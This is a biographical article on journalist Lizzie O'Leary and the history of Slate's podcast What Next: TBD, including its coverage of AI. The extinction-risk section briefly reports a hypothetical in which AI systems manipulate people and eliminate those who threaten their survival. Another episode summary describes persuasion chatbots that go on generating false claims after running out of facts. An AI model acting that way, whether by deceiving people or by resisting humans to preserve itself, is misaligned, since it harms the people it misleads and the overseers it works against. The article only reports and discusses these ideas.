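# Lizzie O'Leary: her career from Bloomberg, CNN and Marketplace to Slate's What Next: TBD

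## Reporting and radio before Slate, 2001 to 2019

Lizzie O'Leary is an American journalist who hosts What Next: TBD, the online magazine Slate's podcast about technology, power and the future. Her background is in economic reporting. She covered the financial crisis from Washington for Bloomberg Television, briefly covered transport and regulation at CNN, and then hosted a weekly hour-long public radio show about money. She occasionally dealt with technology in those jobs, but it was never her main subject.

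### ABC News, Columbia and New York radio

O'Leary began at ABC News, where she worked on the coverage of the September 11, 2001 attacks. That coverage won a Peabody Award, among the most respected prizes in American broadcasting. CNN, which hired her a decade later, called her a member of the winning team but didn't describe her role, so the award is better evidence about the newsroom she started in than about her own reporting.

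O'Leary earned a bachelor's degree, cum laude, from Williams College in Massachusetts. After ABC, she earned a master's degree with honours from Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism in 2003. From 2003 to 2006 she was a producer and reporter for the public radio network NPR, according to *Speaker Biography*, a profile from her Bloomberg years by the conference organiser World Congress.

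Some of her work from the NPR years was local news. WNYC's *Lizzie O'Leary*, an archive from New York City's public radio station, contains short reports from August and September 2005. In one, she reported that the number of New Yorkers receiving food stamps had dropped by more than 18,000 in a month, the largest monthly fall since Michael Bloomberg became mayor, and that advocates for the poor could not explain it. In another, she reported that petrol in the city had reached a record of nearly three dollars a gallon, though drivers had paid more in 1981, adjusted for inflation. She also covered the "Chinatown buses", cash businesses that had started by carrying Chinese restaurant workers and now sold seats to Boston for fifteen dollars.

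Two more stories from that August deal with security after September 11. On WNYC, she reported on a New York Civil Liberties Union lawsuit against random bag searches on the subway, which five local men had joined as plaintiffs. The next day she did a story that is about the closest her early work comes to technology, on sensors in subway stations and around Midtown. The Department of Homeland Security was using them to study how air moved and learn what a release of poison gas would do.

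### Bloomberg Television

She moved from NPR to Bloomberg Television, where she stayed until January 2012. She travelled with Barack Obama's presidential campaign in 2008, then reported from the White House, the Treasury and Capitol Hill. She was also a regular panellist on the network's Friday politics programme, *Political Capital with Al Hunt*. In Adweek's *FishbowlDC Interview*, from those years, she said the change from radio meant learning "a new visual language", which was hard to use in stories involving numbers.

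O'Leary mainly covered the global credit crisis, the collapse of the housing market and the government's rescue of the financial system, for which Congress had approved $700 billion. On 10 February 2009, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner was due to announce how he would spend the second half of that money. She appeared that day in a segment about the announcement on The Takeaway, a public radio news programme she returned to eleven years later. She accompanied Geithner on several trips, including one to a meeting of G-20 finance ministers in November 2009, and interviewed him in Mumbai in 2010.

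Her best-known Bloomberg story was about the bankruptcy of Chrysler, the smallest of the three big Detroit carmakers. CNN credited her with being the first to report that the company would file for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court oversees the reorganisation of its debts. World Congress made much the same claim and dated her report to April 2009. Other reports from that month support part of the claim.

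Chrysler's bankruptcy was not a surprise. Obama's car industry task force had rejected the company's restructuring plan in March and given it 30 days to try again, according to an Associated Press story carried in MPR News' *Chrysler files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy* (2009). On 24 April the New York Times reported that the Treasury was finalising plans for a Chapter 11 filing as early as the following week, and Democracy Now!'s *US Prepares for Chrysler Bankruptcy* (2009) relayed the report the same day.

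On 29 April, citing unnamed people involved in the matter, Bloomberg reported that Obama would announce Chrysler's bankruptcy the next day, along with an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat. *Obama To Announce Chrysler Bankruptcy Tomorrow* (2009), a post on the financial blog Zero Hedge, reproduces an early version of the story, published before the stock market closed. In *Obama Said to Plan for Chrysler Bankruptcy, Alliance (Update3)*, Higgins (2009) pasted a later version into a motoring forum. It reported that the Treasury had raised its offer to Chrysler's lenders from $2 billion to $2.25 billion in cash, in return for forgiving $6.9 billion of debt. One source still thought a filing might be unnecessary, but Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on 30 April.

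So Bloomberg had the timing right a day ahead, though it is less clear whether it was alone. Hirsch (2009), in *Chrysler hits the wall*, a Marketplace blog post of 29 April, described a variety of stories based on unnamed sources and linked to Bloomberg's as one of them. Neither copy of the Bloomberg story carries a reporter's name, but this is only weak evidence against O'Leary, since a television correspondent can break a story on air without a byline. Still, the evidence for her own part comes from biographies that she or her employers had reason to make flattering. "First" can apply at most to the news that the announcement would come on 30 April, because The New York Times had reported the preparations for a filing five days earlier.

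### A year at CNN

CNN hired O'Leary on 12 January 2012, according to TVWeek's *CNN Hires Washington Correspondent* (2012), although Talking Biz News' *Lizzie O'Leary leaving CNN* gives 2010 as the year she joined. She took the new post of aviation and regulation correspondent, covering all US transport by air, rail, sea and space, as well as the many federal agencies whose rules affect daily life. Sam Feist, the network's Washington bureau chief, described the appointment as part of an expansion of reporting from the capital.

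O'Leary worked at CNN for about six months before going on medical leave in July 2012, and she left the network the following January, Adweek reported. "I'm sick, and I'm leaving to work on getting better," she told Politico. Her later biographies list her CNN title but no particular story, which is unsurprising given her short time there.

### Marketplace

O'Leary next returned to radio and economics at Marketplace, a family of public radio programmes on business and the economy. Its producer, American Public Media (2013), announced on 19 June 2013 that she would join as host and correspondent. She started on 22 July in the New York bureau.

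O'Leary was to be the main substitute host for all the Marketplace programmes: the flagship evening show with Kai Ryssdal, the Marketplace Morning Report with David Brancaccio, the personal finance programme Marketplace Money, and Marketplace Tech. When she wasn't filling in, she would report on the intersection of politics, policy and Wall Street, work similar to what she had done at Bloomberg. American Public Media put the audience at nearly 10 million listeners a week across more than 500 stations.

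In the same announcement, O'Leary said she admired Marketplace, her new employer, for telling business and economic stories the best possible way, "by making them about people". That meant starting with someone affected by a policy or a price and explaining the economics through that person, and within a year she was reporting that way herself. In early 2014, for a story about gentrification, she walked around Harlem with Brittny Kone, a 34-year-old who had grown up there. They talked about how the neighborhood had changed since Kone's childhood and how the change had affected her decisions about money.

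### Marketplace Weekend

On 9 April 2014 Deborah Clark, the executive producer of the Marketplace programmes, announced that a new one-hour show hosted by O'Leary would replace Marketplace Money from the weekend of 28 June. Roush (2014) printed Clark's memo in *“Marketplace Weekend” with O'Leary to launch in June*, on the trade site Talking Biz News. In the memo, Clark cited the Harlem story as an example of how the programme would show the wider economy at work in everyday lives.

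Marketplace Money had covered personal finance. Clark's audience research still showed strong interest in the subject, so she extended it to the weekday shows as well and broadened the weekend team's brief. The weekend programme would put business and economic news first, with interviews, an analysis of the week's figures and more technology coverage. American Public Media told stations that the change would let the programme respond more flexibly to events.

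Stations that carried the old show kept their subscriptions at the same price. They could broadcast the hour-long programme at any time between 8 p.m. on Friday and 6 a.m. on Monday, Eastern time. Because the window was so long, the programme could not follow the day's headlines. O'Leary was to cover the week's main economic stories, examine what had happened and whom it affected, and prepare listeners for the week ahead.

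Before the launch, American Public Media described four planned segments to stations, of which the most characteristic was "The Weekend Number". Marketplace's weekday evening show was known for "doing the numbers", its rundown of how the markets had closed. The weekend version would explain one figure from the week's news, then send O'Leary out of the studio to meet the people behind it. The segment put her 2013 remark into practice, though the producers clearly shared the idea and may well have had it first.

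"This Week/Next Week" was an attempt to involve the audience in the reporting. Each show would leave listeners with a question about money or the economy. The team would discuss it with them online over the following days, and O'Leary would then discuss it on air with an expert or someone in the news. Clark had cited O'Leary's strong social media presence as an asset for this side of the programme. The programme also included "My Money Story", in which storytellers narrated their own pieces about money, true or invented.

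In the fourth segment, "Tech IRL" (for "in real life"), O'Leary and Ben Johnson, then the host of Marketplace Tech, discussed where the digital and offline worlds overlap and conflict. Of her work before Slate, this is the closest to the podcast she hosts now, but it was one segment in an hour about money, and she shared it with Johnson, who covered technology.

Marketplace's archive of her work lists 333 stories, and a sample from the last eighteen months shows how broad the programme had become. Marketplace's *Lizzie O'Leary* lists 2017 stories on the legal guidelines for Donald Trump's plan to put his business in a trust, why the New York subway's troubles mattered to the economy beyond the city, and what cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, would do to Ohio during its opioid crisis. It also includes a story on how Heinz came to dominate ketchup. When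 share prices swung sharply in February 2018, she gathered experts to answer listeners' questions, much as originally planned for the show.

Little of that sample concerns technology. A weekly news discussion in January 2017 covered the economic threat from Russian hacking. In February 2018 Marketplace published her piece on how the video game industry outsources its labour and the market forces behind this. She approached both subjects through economics.

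Biographies written after the programme ended usually say that O'Leary created and hosted it. Clark's memo at the time, however, named her as host and referred to a team developing the segments. A later Marketplace biography, which survives in Grabien's entry for her, said that she "spearheaded the launch". These accounts are compatible, since a host can shape a new show from the start without having decided to replace the old one, a decision that seems to have been Clark's.

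Marketplace Weekend ran for four years. In *A note about Marketplace Weekend*, Clark (2018) told listeners on 16 May that production would stop at the end of June and that "best of" episodes would follow in July. She said ending the show would free Marketplace to invest in new platforms and concentrate on its flagship broadcasts, including Marketplace Tech. She gave no audience figures and did not criticise the programme's quality. Many of the staff moved to digital and on-demand work within Marketplace. O'Leary chose to leave her formal role after the last episode but agreed to keep filling in as a host.

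### Magazines and The Takeaway

After Marketplace Weekend, O'Leary no longer had a single employer setting her beat. Crosscut's *Lizzie O'Leary*, a speaker profile for a 2023 festival, lists the New York Times Magazine among the outlets she has reported for, and The Daily Beast lists the BBC World Service. She also wrote an essay for The Cut, a site published by New York magazine, about sexual harassment of reporters by their sources.

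She also wrote for The Atlantic. One article gave an immigration lawyer's account of what she had seen at the US border. Its headline came from the lawyer's description of dirty, scared and hungry children. Government Executive's *Author Archive*, which republished the article, lists O'Leary as a contributing editor of The Atlantic, while Crosscut lists her as a contributing writer. Neither title means a staff job, and she may have held both at different times.

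Her longest spell of broadcasting outside Slate in these years was on The Takeaway, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. WNYC's archive has about thirty segments under her name from 6 to 30 April 2020, when she was standing in for Tanzina Vega. The programme called her the guest host in *How Big Tech is Thriving During COVID-19* (2020), and WNYC credits her as host of that segment. She returned for the week of 3 May 2021, when the subjects ranged from cancer diagnoses and homelessness in Washington to two stand-up comedians returning to the stage. WNYC does not give her role that week, but she was probably standing in again, since such a range of subjects over five days is more typical of a host than a reporter.

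Most of the April 2020 segments were about the pandemic's effects on specific groups: farmers who had lost their restaurant customers, disabled pupils cut off from special education, and small businesses that had applied for federal loans just as the money ran out. A few were about technology. The 9 April segment covered the new surveillance measures that governments had brought in against the virus, which alarmed privacy advocates. The segment five days later was about whether social media could help to track the spread of disease, and the one on 30 April was about how Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft were getting through a slump that had devastated most of the economy.

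## How What Next: TBD began and what it set out to cover

When O'Leary stood in on The Takeaway in April 2020, she had been hosting What Next: TBD for about six months. Slate gave the show the feed and subscribers of its technology podcast, If Then, and based the format largely on What Next, its daily news podcast, which was then less than a year old.

### If Then, 2017 to 2019

Slate said in a trailer for If Then that the show would start on 2 November. The trailer gives no year, but the feed dates from 27 October 2017, according to Slate's entry in a podcast directory. April Glaser and Will Oremus hosted the show from the start, and Slate advertised that they didn't always agree.

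The September 2018 episode *Reshuffling the Podcasting Deck* is typical of If Then's format. Oremus and Glaser spent the first 15 minutes on the week's news, including the departure of Instagram's founders and a Senate hearing on consumer data. They then spent nearly 20 minutes interviewing Nick Quah, who wrote Hot Pod, a newsletter about the podcast industry. They closed with "Don't Close My Tabs", a segment of reading recommendations. Slate presented the show with Future Tense, its partnership with Arizona State University and the think tank New America.

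Oremus was the first of If Then's two founding hosts to leave, and he had gone by the summer of 2019. Glaser later had her "former co-host" back for an episode, reposted by MacSurfer, about why technology journalism had become more critical. On 28 August 2019 Shannon Palus presented a 41-minute episode on cosmetic gene editing, built around a short story set in 2060. She may only have been filling in. The episode is still in Slate's *What Next: TBD* feed. If Then ended two months after it came out.

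### What Next and its spin-off

Slate tested What Next in public for four weeks in late 2018, releasing episodes in the late afternoon and early evening. After surveying the audience and making changes, it formally launched the show at 5 a.m. on Monday 7 January 2019, according to Podnews' *Slate launches daily news podcast 'What Next'*. Each episode spent about 20 minutes on one story. That made the show more like the New York Times podcast The Daily than a headline round-up, Washenko wrote in *Slate launches daily news podcast*. The host, Mary Harris, had worked in television and public radio for two decades. She wanted listeners to "understand the forces behind the news, from a human point of view".

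Quah, the newsletter writer who had been If Then's guest a year earlier, reported in Nieman Lab's *Will a merged Vox Media/New York become a bigger player in podcasts?* (1 October 2019) that Slate was developing a weekly technology spin-off of What Next. O'Leary would host, and Ethan Brooks, who had worked on episodes of What Next, would produce. The first episode was due on 25 October.

Slate told If Then's subscribers about the change the day before, in a short notice in their feed titled *Announcement*. Slate said that the new show was taking over the feed "as of now" and would start "tomorrow, October 25th". The notice has no year, but Quah's report shows that it was 2019, when 25 October was a Friday. Subscribers would receive the new show automatically. Slate also encouraged them to subscribe to What Next, where they would hear Harris from Monday to Thursday and O'Leary on Fridays.

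Slate gave them no reason for the change, so what follows is inferred from the timing. The change had practical advantages. The daily feed got a Friday episode with its own host, and the new show got an existing audience interested in technology. Slate was also replacing a programme that had already lost one of its hosts.

Slate also did not explain why it chose an economics broadcaster, though O'Leary's statement, which Quah printed, comes closest to an answer. She wanted the show to examine how the world was changing and "who benefits from those changes (and who doesn't)". She said she had always been interested in unseen power and how it affects daily life. An economics reporter would ask much the same questions about a bank rescue or a cut to Medicaid. Harris had also come from public radio, so Slate chose an experienced broadcaster both times. O'Leary's four years hosting Marketplace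 Weekend were probably a stronger qualification than the technology segment she had shared there.

### The remit in Slate's words

Slate described *If Then* as a show about "technology, society, and power". The show's page gives examples ranging from fake news on Facebook to "the algorithms that want your job" and Uber drivers who want a job with benefits. The hosts would interview industry figures, academics and technology journalists, and explain both how the technology works and the ideologies, incentives and biases behind it.

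Slate's launch notice for TBD kept much of this, including fake news and algorithms as examples, and added fake meat and augmented reality. Fake meat was not really new, since If Then had released an episode called "Fake Meat Designed for Carnivores" on 10 April 2019, and Slate still lists it in the feed. The subtitle became "Tech, power, and the future", which kept "power" but dropped "society".

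The larger addition was a wider range of planned guests. TBD would examine the "often hidden forces shaping our world" and interview people who study those forces, create them or feel their effects, whereas If Then's list of interviewees had been entirely professional. The phrase about forces resembles Harris's description of What Next, and including the people affected fits both Harris's "human point of view" and O'Leary's work at Marketplace.

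The current description is shorter and vaguer. It keeps the four examples and calls the show "a clear-eyed look into the future", with O'Leary as guide to the technology industry "and the world it's creating for us to live in". It omits the hidden forces and the promise to interview people affected by them. The show's Apple Podcasts page still used this wording in June 2026. In its media kit for advertisers, Slate lists the show under "Business & Tech", next to its finance podcast Slate Money.

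None of these descriptions defines technology, and the producers have interpreted it broadly. Slate's episode list shows 49 new episodes in 2021, nine of them about Covid vaccines, tests or treatments. One looked at why the booking websites worked so badly, which is clearly a technology story. Others, on booster shots and the delay in full approval of the vaccines, would have suited a health programme. Other episodes that year covered the Texas power failures, drought on the Colorado River and the state of American railways.

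Money and politics come up just as often. In 2021 the show covered the rise of GameStop's share price and El Salvador's adoption of Bitcoin. In spring 2026 it covered private credit, or loans made outside regulated banks. That summer it discussed whether Americans could trust the official jobs report, a topic that would also have suited Marketplace Weekend.

O'Leary has also returned to aviation, her old beat at CNN. The episode in the show's second week, on 1 November 2019, covered the two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, and how pilots react when automated systems fail. An episode in May 2026 covered the collapse of Spirit Airlines and its expected effect on summer travel. Slate listed it without a technological angle. Both episodes had a guest from The Air Current, an aviation news site.

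An interview from the first year is a good example of the show's remit. On 22 May 2020 O'Leary talked to Kara Swisher, a technology journalist and co-host of the podcast Pivot, about Elon Musk. The coronavirus had shut down manufacturing across California in March and April, and Musk wanted to start making cars again. Officials in Alameda County blocked him, so he took the dispute public and, according to Slate's summary, won. The 19-minute episode was about how far the head of a technology company could push a local government during a public health emergency, which is close to what O'Leary had said she wanted to investigate. But the programme had also promised to hear from people affected by these forces, and Swisher was the only guest, with no factory worker or county official interviewed.

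### Format, schedule and staff

That episode had the usual structure of one subject and one guest, though some episodes have two or three guests. Most run between 21 and 29 minutes, with a median of 24, according to Slate's entry in another podcast directory. The *If Then* episodes described above were longer and had several segments, so TBD's format is closer to that of *What Next*. Episodes still go out in both TBD's own feed and Slate's *What Next* feed. An interview with Jack Conte, the chief executive of the membership site Patreon, appeared in both on 22 May 2026.

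Podcast directories date TBD to 2017, two years before it began, because it inherited If Then's feed. They also list 677 episodes for TBD as of June 2026, but perhaps a hundred of those are If Then episodes, since that show came out weekly for almost two years.

TBD was a Friday show for its first two years. The earliest Sunday episode in Slate's list, from 6 February 2022, is an interview with the journalist Clive Thompson about COBOL, a programming language from the 1960s that banks still depend on. Slate also lists episodes on the next three Sundays, including one on the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX on 20 February, so the Sunday episodes probably began on 6 February. The show kept up a pace of about two episodes a week, releasing 107 in 2025.

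O'Leary does not present every episode of TBD, so the credits matter when attributing an interview to her. In 2021 Slate credited six of the 49 new episodes to colleagues, four to Henry Grabar and two to Seth Stevenson. Sonari Glinton and Mary C. Curtis stood in during the summer of 2022. Slate has also filled holiday weeks with repeats.

The show's production staff has gradually merged with What Next's. Brooks produced the show at its launch, and Alyssa Edes produced an episode in August 2021. In early 2026 the credits listed Evan Campbell and Patrick Fort. By June they also listed Rob Gunther and Madeline Thames-Ducharme, with Paige Osburn as senior supervising producer of both shows, according to Slate's page for the podcast. The hosts also work across the two shows. In an episode of the occasional series "TBD Tries", released on 17 May 2026, Harris and her daughter discussed the children's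 gaming platform Roblox with a Bloomberg reporter.

Subscribers to Slate Plus, the magazine's paid membership, hear the show without advertisements. In June 2026 the subscription cost $9.99 a month or $99.99 a year on Apple Podcasts. Slate was offering members bonus segments by January 2022, and by the summer of 2026 it was also releasing separate short episodes for them. One of these, *A.I. Vs. Eh, I'm Walkin' 'Ere!*, covered New York's moratorium on new data centres in under five minutes. Another was a six-minute episode about running, with Gunther, the producer, as the guest. Not all of the short episodes have much to do with the subjects the show set out to cover.

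Crosscut scheduled a live taping of What Next: TBD at its ideas festival for 3 May 2023. The session, titled "Big Tech's midlife crisis", was about the tech industry's layoffs and unstable profits at the time. O'Leary's guest was Oremus, a founding host of the show's predecessor, If Then, who was by then at the Washington Post. He had already been a guest in February 2022, when he discussed children's safety in Facebook's virtual reality world.

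### The show in late 2026

Slate was still releasing What Next: TBD in November 2026. A 29-minute episode on Friday 6 November covered technology's role in the midterm elections three days earlier. Campbell, Thames-Ducharme, Fort and Micah Phillips produced it, and all but Phillips also had production credits on that week's What Next.

The Sunday episodes seem to have stopped. Judging by the list that accompanies Slate's August episode *Artificial Intelligence, Very Real Debt*, the show was down to about one free episode a week in the summer of 2026, apart from members' extras. In November, the Slate news feed that carried the Friday episode had nothing from TBD on the following Sunday. Slate was still advertising episodes on Fridays and Sundays in June, but that schedule may be out of date.

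O'Leary is very probably still the host. Slate named her in the show's description in June 2026. The notes for the November episode list the guest and the producers but no host. This is weak evidence of a change, because Slate also left the host out of its episode notes that spring, when the show's description named O'Leary.

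## How the show came to cover AI, 2019 to 2026

In its first years, What Next: TBD covered algorithms and automation more often than it covered AI by name. Only one of the first 22 episodes, up to 27 March 2020, has AI in its title on Slate's list: "Did Money Corrupt an A.I. Utopia?", from 28 February 2020. It was probably about OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. If so, the show covered the central conflict between OpenAI's non-profit origins and its commercial funding almost three years before most people had heard of the company.

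Slate lists the second episode, about the Boeing 737 Max, as "The Price of Automating Aviation". "Do Algorithms Make Sentencing Fairer?" followed on 3 January 2020. In autumn 2021 Slate released episodes on Zillow, the property site that was then buying houses itself; on how schools monitor their pupils; and on the bots that buy up new trainers. All of these episodes were about software making or shaping decisions that people used to make, a natural subject for a show about unseen power.

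### ChatGPT and the first interviews

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nine days later the show put out "Let's Talk, Chatbots". Emily Peck, a co-host of Slate Money, hosted it in O'Leary's place, so the episode doesn't reveal how O'Leary first approached the subject.

One of O'Leary's own early interviews on generative AI, which produces text and images, was with Will Oremus of the Washington Post, the former If Then host. Slate lists her as host of the episode, *Did A.I. Write This Headline?*, which covered companies' conviction that AI was ready to go into consumer electronics, homes and industry. The episode notes include the question "What's the worst that can happen?" They are undated, but they present the spread of chatbots and AI art as news, which suggests 2023.

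That year the show began to cover several aspects of AI. An episode on AI-generated actors came out on 11 June, according to Slate. Between 27 October and 17 November, four of the seven episodes on Slate's list were about AI in some form. The first was about self-driving cars, after the operator Cruise had taken all its driverless vehicles off the roads. The next covered President Biden's orders on AI, and Slate promised to explain what they would and would not address. The last was about fake pornographic images at a school.

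The remaining episode of the four is closest to O'Leary's old work on the economy. Slate's *Will A.I. Take My Job?* is about a review website where new bylines suddenly appeared while the newsroom was negotiating with management. Information about the new contributors was hard to find, and the question was whether they were real people. The guest was Will Sommer, then a media reporter at the Washington Post. The story shows why workers might suspect their employer's motives long before anyone has measured AI's effect on jobs, though one newsroom's experience can't settle what that effect will be.

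### O'Leary's interview about OpenAI

O'Leary showed her own thinking about AI most clearly in a late 2023 interview with Karen Hao, a contributing writer for The Atlantic who was working on a book about the AI industry. ChatGPT had been out for about a year. OpenAI's board had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he had won his job back within days.

OpenAI had an unusual structure, in which a non-profit board with a mission to benefit humanity controlled a company that could make a limited profit and had attracted $13 billion from Microsoft. Hao thought the board had done its job. The directors had the right to remove Altman as chief executive if they believed he was leading the company away from its mission, and he had helped write the rules that gave them this power. She accepted much of the criticism of how they did it.

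In her introduction, O'Leary said that with so much money at stake, the idea that the AI business could regulate itself seemed "almost painfully naive". She called the affair "a morality play for the industry". These remarks come from her own narration, so they count as her view, unlike a question to a guest. They are about corporate power, though, and she could have said much the same about another kind of business, such as a bank.

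O'Leary asked whether Altman now had more power, and Hao guessed that he did, though it depended on how far the new directors sided with him. O'Leary noted that the new board was all men and asked whether Hao worried about "so much power in the hands of such a small group of people". Hao replied that a board of only three would worry her whoever was on it, and that one woman or one non-white director might have given a false sense that the board represented society.

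O'Leary then said she had recently landed in San Francisco, where every other billboard seemed to advertise an AI company, yet she found it hard to say how much the technology was changing. "How can we know how much AI is impacting our lives already?" she asked. Hao said we can't, because companies develop it in secret. People may recognize that AI is in use without knowing whose it is, and then they can't tell how far to trust a result or whom to challenge when it is wrong. Hao advised asking teachers and local officials how they were using AI or planned to use it.

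### How much of the show is about AI

After that busy autumn, the show continued to cover AI, but the 2024 American election and Elon Musk's part in it later pushed the subject aside. In spring 2024 the show interviewed a reporter about spam obituaries, which Slate's *Google’s Scam Obituary Problem* says were edging out sincere ones with the help of AI and skilful manipulation of Google's search results. Slate also lists "Meet the Trump Campaign's A.I. Guy" from about that time. But of the 43 episodes released from 13 September 2024 to 2 February 2025, including one short bonus for members, only three were mainly about AI, judging by Slate's descriptions. Six had Musk's name in the title.

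A year later the balance was very different. Slate listed 12 new episodes between 23 November 2025 and 11 January 2026, and seven were wholly or largely about AI. Five of 15 consecutive episodes in early and spring 2026 were too. These periods are too short to establish a steady trend, because a single election or war can change the count, but they show that AI had become a subject the show returned to every few weeks, whatever else was in the news.

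### Money and the companies

Much of the show's recent AI coverage is about whether the technology makes economic sense. In September 2025 the guest was Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and hosts the podcast Better Offline. According to Slate's *Is the A.I. Bubble Bursting?* (2025), companies had promised that AI could do everything "except feasibly turn a profit", yet investment in it had become a pillar of the American economy. Slate chose the interview as one of its favourites of the year and repeated it in December.

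An episode of 2 February 2025 covered DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that had released an open-source model that was cheaper to produce and used less energy. Zeyi Yang, a senior writer at WIRED, discussed where the company had come from and whether what Slate called panic in Silicon Valley and Washington was justified. A cheaper competitor is bad for a company that has spent heavily to stay ahead but may be good for its customers, so this was a separate question from Zitron's, which was whether anyone would earn back the investment.

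The show also covered the electricity and buildings that AI requires. In October 2024 it asked why Microsoft was paying more than a billion dollars to bring back Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant known for its partial meltdown in 1979. On 19 December 2025, according to Slate, Eric Berger, who covers space for Ars Technica, discussed whether Musk's company SpaceX could make data centres in orbit work. The show was still covering the industry's finances in August 2026, with "Artificial Intelligence, Very Real Debt", and a short episode for members that summer covered the politics of New York's data-centre moratorium.

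In Slate's *Chatbots All The Way Down*, guest Gerrit De Vynck of the Washington Post explained why AI companies weren't waiting for consumer demand. If he is right, the number of products with a chatbot is a poor measure of how many people wanted one.

OpenAI gets more attention than any other AI developer. Hao returned to the show on 23 May 2025, after her book *Empire of AI* came out. Slate's *Inside OpenAI's Empire* (2025) describes a company that started as a non-profit devoted to safe AI and became obsessed with artificial general intelligence, "even if they don't quite know what that is". The term usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The episode was about how OpenAI had persuaded everyone that such a system was inevitable and that OpenAI should be the one to control it.

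Two episodes in spring 2026 were about OpenAI. Mike Isaac of the New York Times discussed why the company had paid millions of dollars for a technology talk show while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker then discussed Sam Altman's character. Slate joked in its summary of the Marantz episode that anyone who had as much trouble getting along with humans as Altman might also be eager for an AI revolution. The summary is unsigned, and it is better evidence of the tone Slate uses to promote the programme than of what Marantz or O'Leary thinks.

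### Government and war

The show's two main episodes on Donald Trump's AI policy came out two days apart. On 5 December 2025, Ryan Mac of the New York Times discussed the conflicts of interest of the president's "AI and crypto czar", a technology investor whose government role covered the industries he knew best. On 7 December, De Vynck discussed Trump's wish to remove regulation and the Republicans who weren't sure about it.

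In spring 2026 the show's guest was Summer Lee, a Democratic member of Congress from Pennsylvania who wanted limits on AI in policing and immigration enforcement. Slate presented her as concerned that AI could repeat historical discrimination while the industry spent millions to stay unregulated. Lee was promoting a position, so the interview is better evidence of what she wanted than of how often these systems go wrong.

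On 12 December 2025 David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies persuasion, discussed chatbots that try to change voters' minds. Voters respond better to factual claims than to emotional appeals or fear, according to Slate's summary, but a chatbot will keep producing claims after it has run out of facts. Using the most effective method therefore makes a chatbot more likely to produce false claims.

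Two more episodes dealt with weapons. On 30 November 2025 Josh Keating, a senior correspondent at Vox, discussed AI and nuclear arms. The question in the episode summary was how much of the decision-making people will hand over to AI, on the assumption that armed forces will use it somewhere. In early 2026 Steven Feldstein, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed how quickly the use of AI in combat had developed.

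### Abuse, medicine and code

The show's clearest case of direct harm came in the episode of 11 January 2026, about Grok, the chatbot built into Musk's social network X. Users were asking it to undress people, including children, in photographs, and X's leaders were "egging them on", in Slate's words. The guest was Jason Koebler, a founder of the technology news site 404 Media. The show had covered fake pornography at a school in 2023, but now a large platform was supplying the tool, which made it much harder to cover the story without discussing the platform's owners.

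The show covered AI in medicine twice in about a year. On 26 January 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler discussed AI that was already doing administrative work in doctors' offices and might soon help with diagnosis. In early 2026, Brittany Trang of Stat News, which covers health and medicine, was the guest for "ChatGPT, MD". By then doctors were using AI to take notes during appointments, and Slate asked whether language models were ready to advise on cases. The two episodes covered much the same question, though the first also covered whether doctors would treat AI's output with enough humility and scepticism.

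The staff took a more practical approach to programming in a spring 2026 episode of "TBD Tries", when they attempted "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Their guests were Slate's chief technology officer, Greg Lavalee, and the journalist Clive Thompson. Slate put "abilities" in quotation marks when it described what AI could do with code. That scepticism looks dated now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but trying the tool was a good way for non-programmers to test the claim that anybody could use it.

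### Extinction risk and safety research

Judging by titles and descriptions, none of the episodes in the Slate lists checked is mainly about whether advanced AI could escape human control, or about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. The lists cover the show's first five months, autumn 2021, parts of 2023 and 2024, the winter of 2024 to 2025, and November 2025 to spring 2026. They leave out most of 2022 and much of 2025, so there may be such episodes in those gaps. An editor's choice of subjects also doesn't show what the host believes.

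The subject does come up in other episodes. In the 2023 interview, O'Leary asked Hao to explain both the existential risk and the "day-to-day risk" to someone outside Silicon Valley. Hao started with the fear that AI could destroy humanity. The argument is that people learn slowly and pass on knowledge badly, whereas a digital system could train on data in months and copy what it learned to other systems at once. If such systems really were intelligent, they might outsmart and manipulate people, and might remove anyone who stood in the way of their survival.

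She called this scenario extremely hypothetical. She said it depended on contested ideas about intelligence and on a system without a body being able to act in the physical world. People who worry about present harms would rather discuss what AI has already done. Her examples were self-driving cars that had killed pedestrians, facial recognition that had contributed to the wrongful arrest of Black men, and hiring software that had rejected women.

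The disagreement is partly about method. People worried about extinction reply that any attempt to look ahead is necessarily hypothetical, an argument Hao acknowledged. Their opponents think fixing today's failures will lead to better systems later. Hao presented both positions but seemed to favor the second, and nobody who held the first was there to answer her. Her weakest objection is the one about bodies, since software can already move money, run machinery and give people instructions.

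Slate's *Who's Afraid of A.I.?*, another 2023 episode, took a similar view. It says the fight for the future "doesn't look like war with Skynet", the murderous computer system in the Terminator films, and was already under way on the picket lines of Hollywood's striking writers. The guests included Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Slate repeated the episode that December among its best of the year.

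### Nine episodes and a listener's complaint

Nine consecutive episodes from spring 2026, listed from oldest to newest, give a fair idea of how AI now fits into the programme. The subjects, guests and running times come from Slate.

| Episode | Subject | Guest and occupation | Mainly AI? | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War Dot Com | The head of Palantir and Western militaries | Jacob Silverman, journalist and author | No | 27:39 |
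| Social Media's Big Tobacco Moment | A court defeat for YouTube and Meta | Ryan Mac, newspaper reporter | No | 23:31 |
| How to Rein in ICE and A.I. | AI in policing and immigration enforcement | Summer Lee, member of Congress | Yes | 30:42 |
| Why Everyone Is Freaking Out About Private Credit | Lending outside regulated banks | Tracy Alloway, financial journalist and podcast host | No | 29:49 |
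| TBD Tries... Vibe Coding | Writing software with AI | Greg Lavalee, Slate's technology chief; Clive Thompson, magazine writer | Yes | 31:16 |
| Why OpenAI Bought a Talk Show | OpenAI's move into media | Mike Isaac, newspaper reporter | Yes | 20:47 |
| Who is Sam Altman Anyway? | OpenAI's chief executive | Andrew Marantz, magazine writer | Yes | 31:25 |
| Everyone Is Lying to You For Money | Cryptocurrency | Ben McKenzie, actor and film director | No | 34:45 |
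| Iran's Memes Are Winning | Online propaganda, including AI videos | Ali Breland, magazine writer | No | 26:37 |

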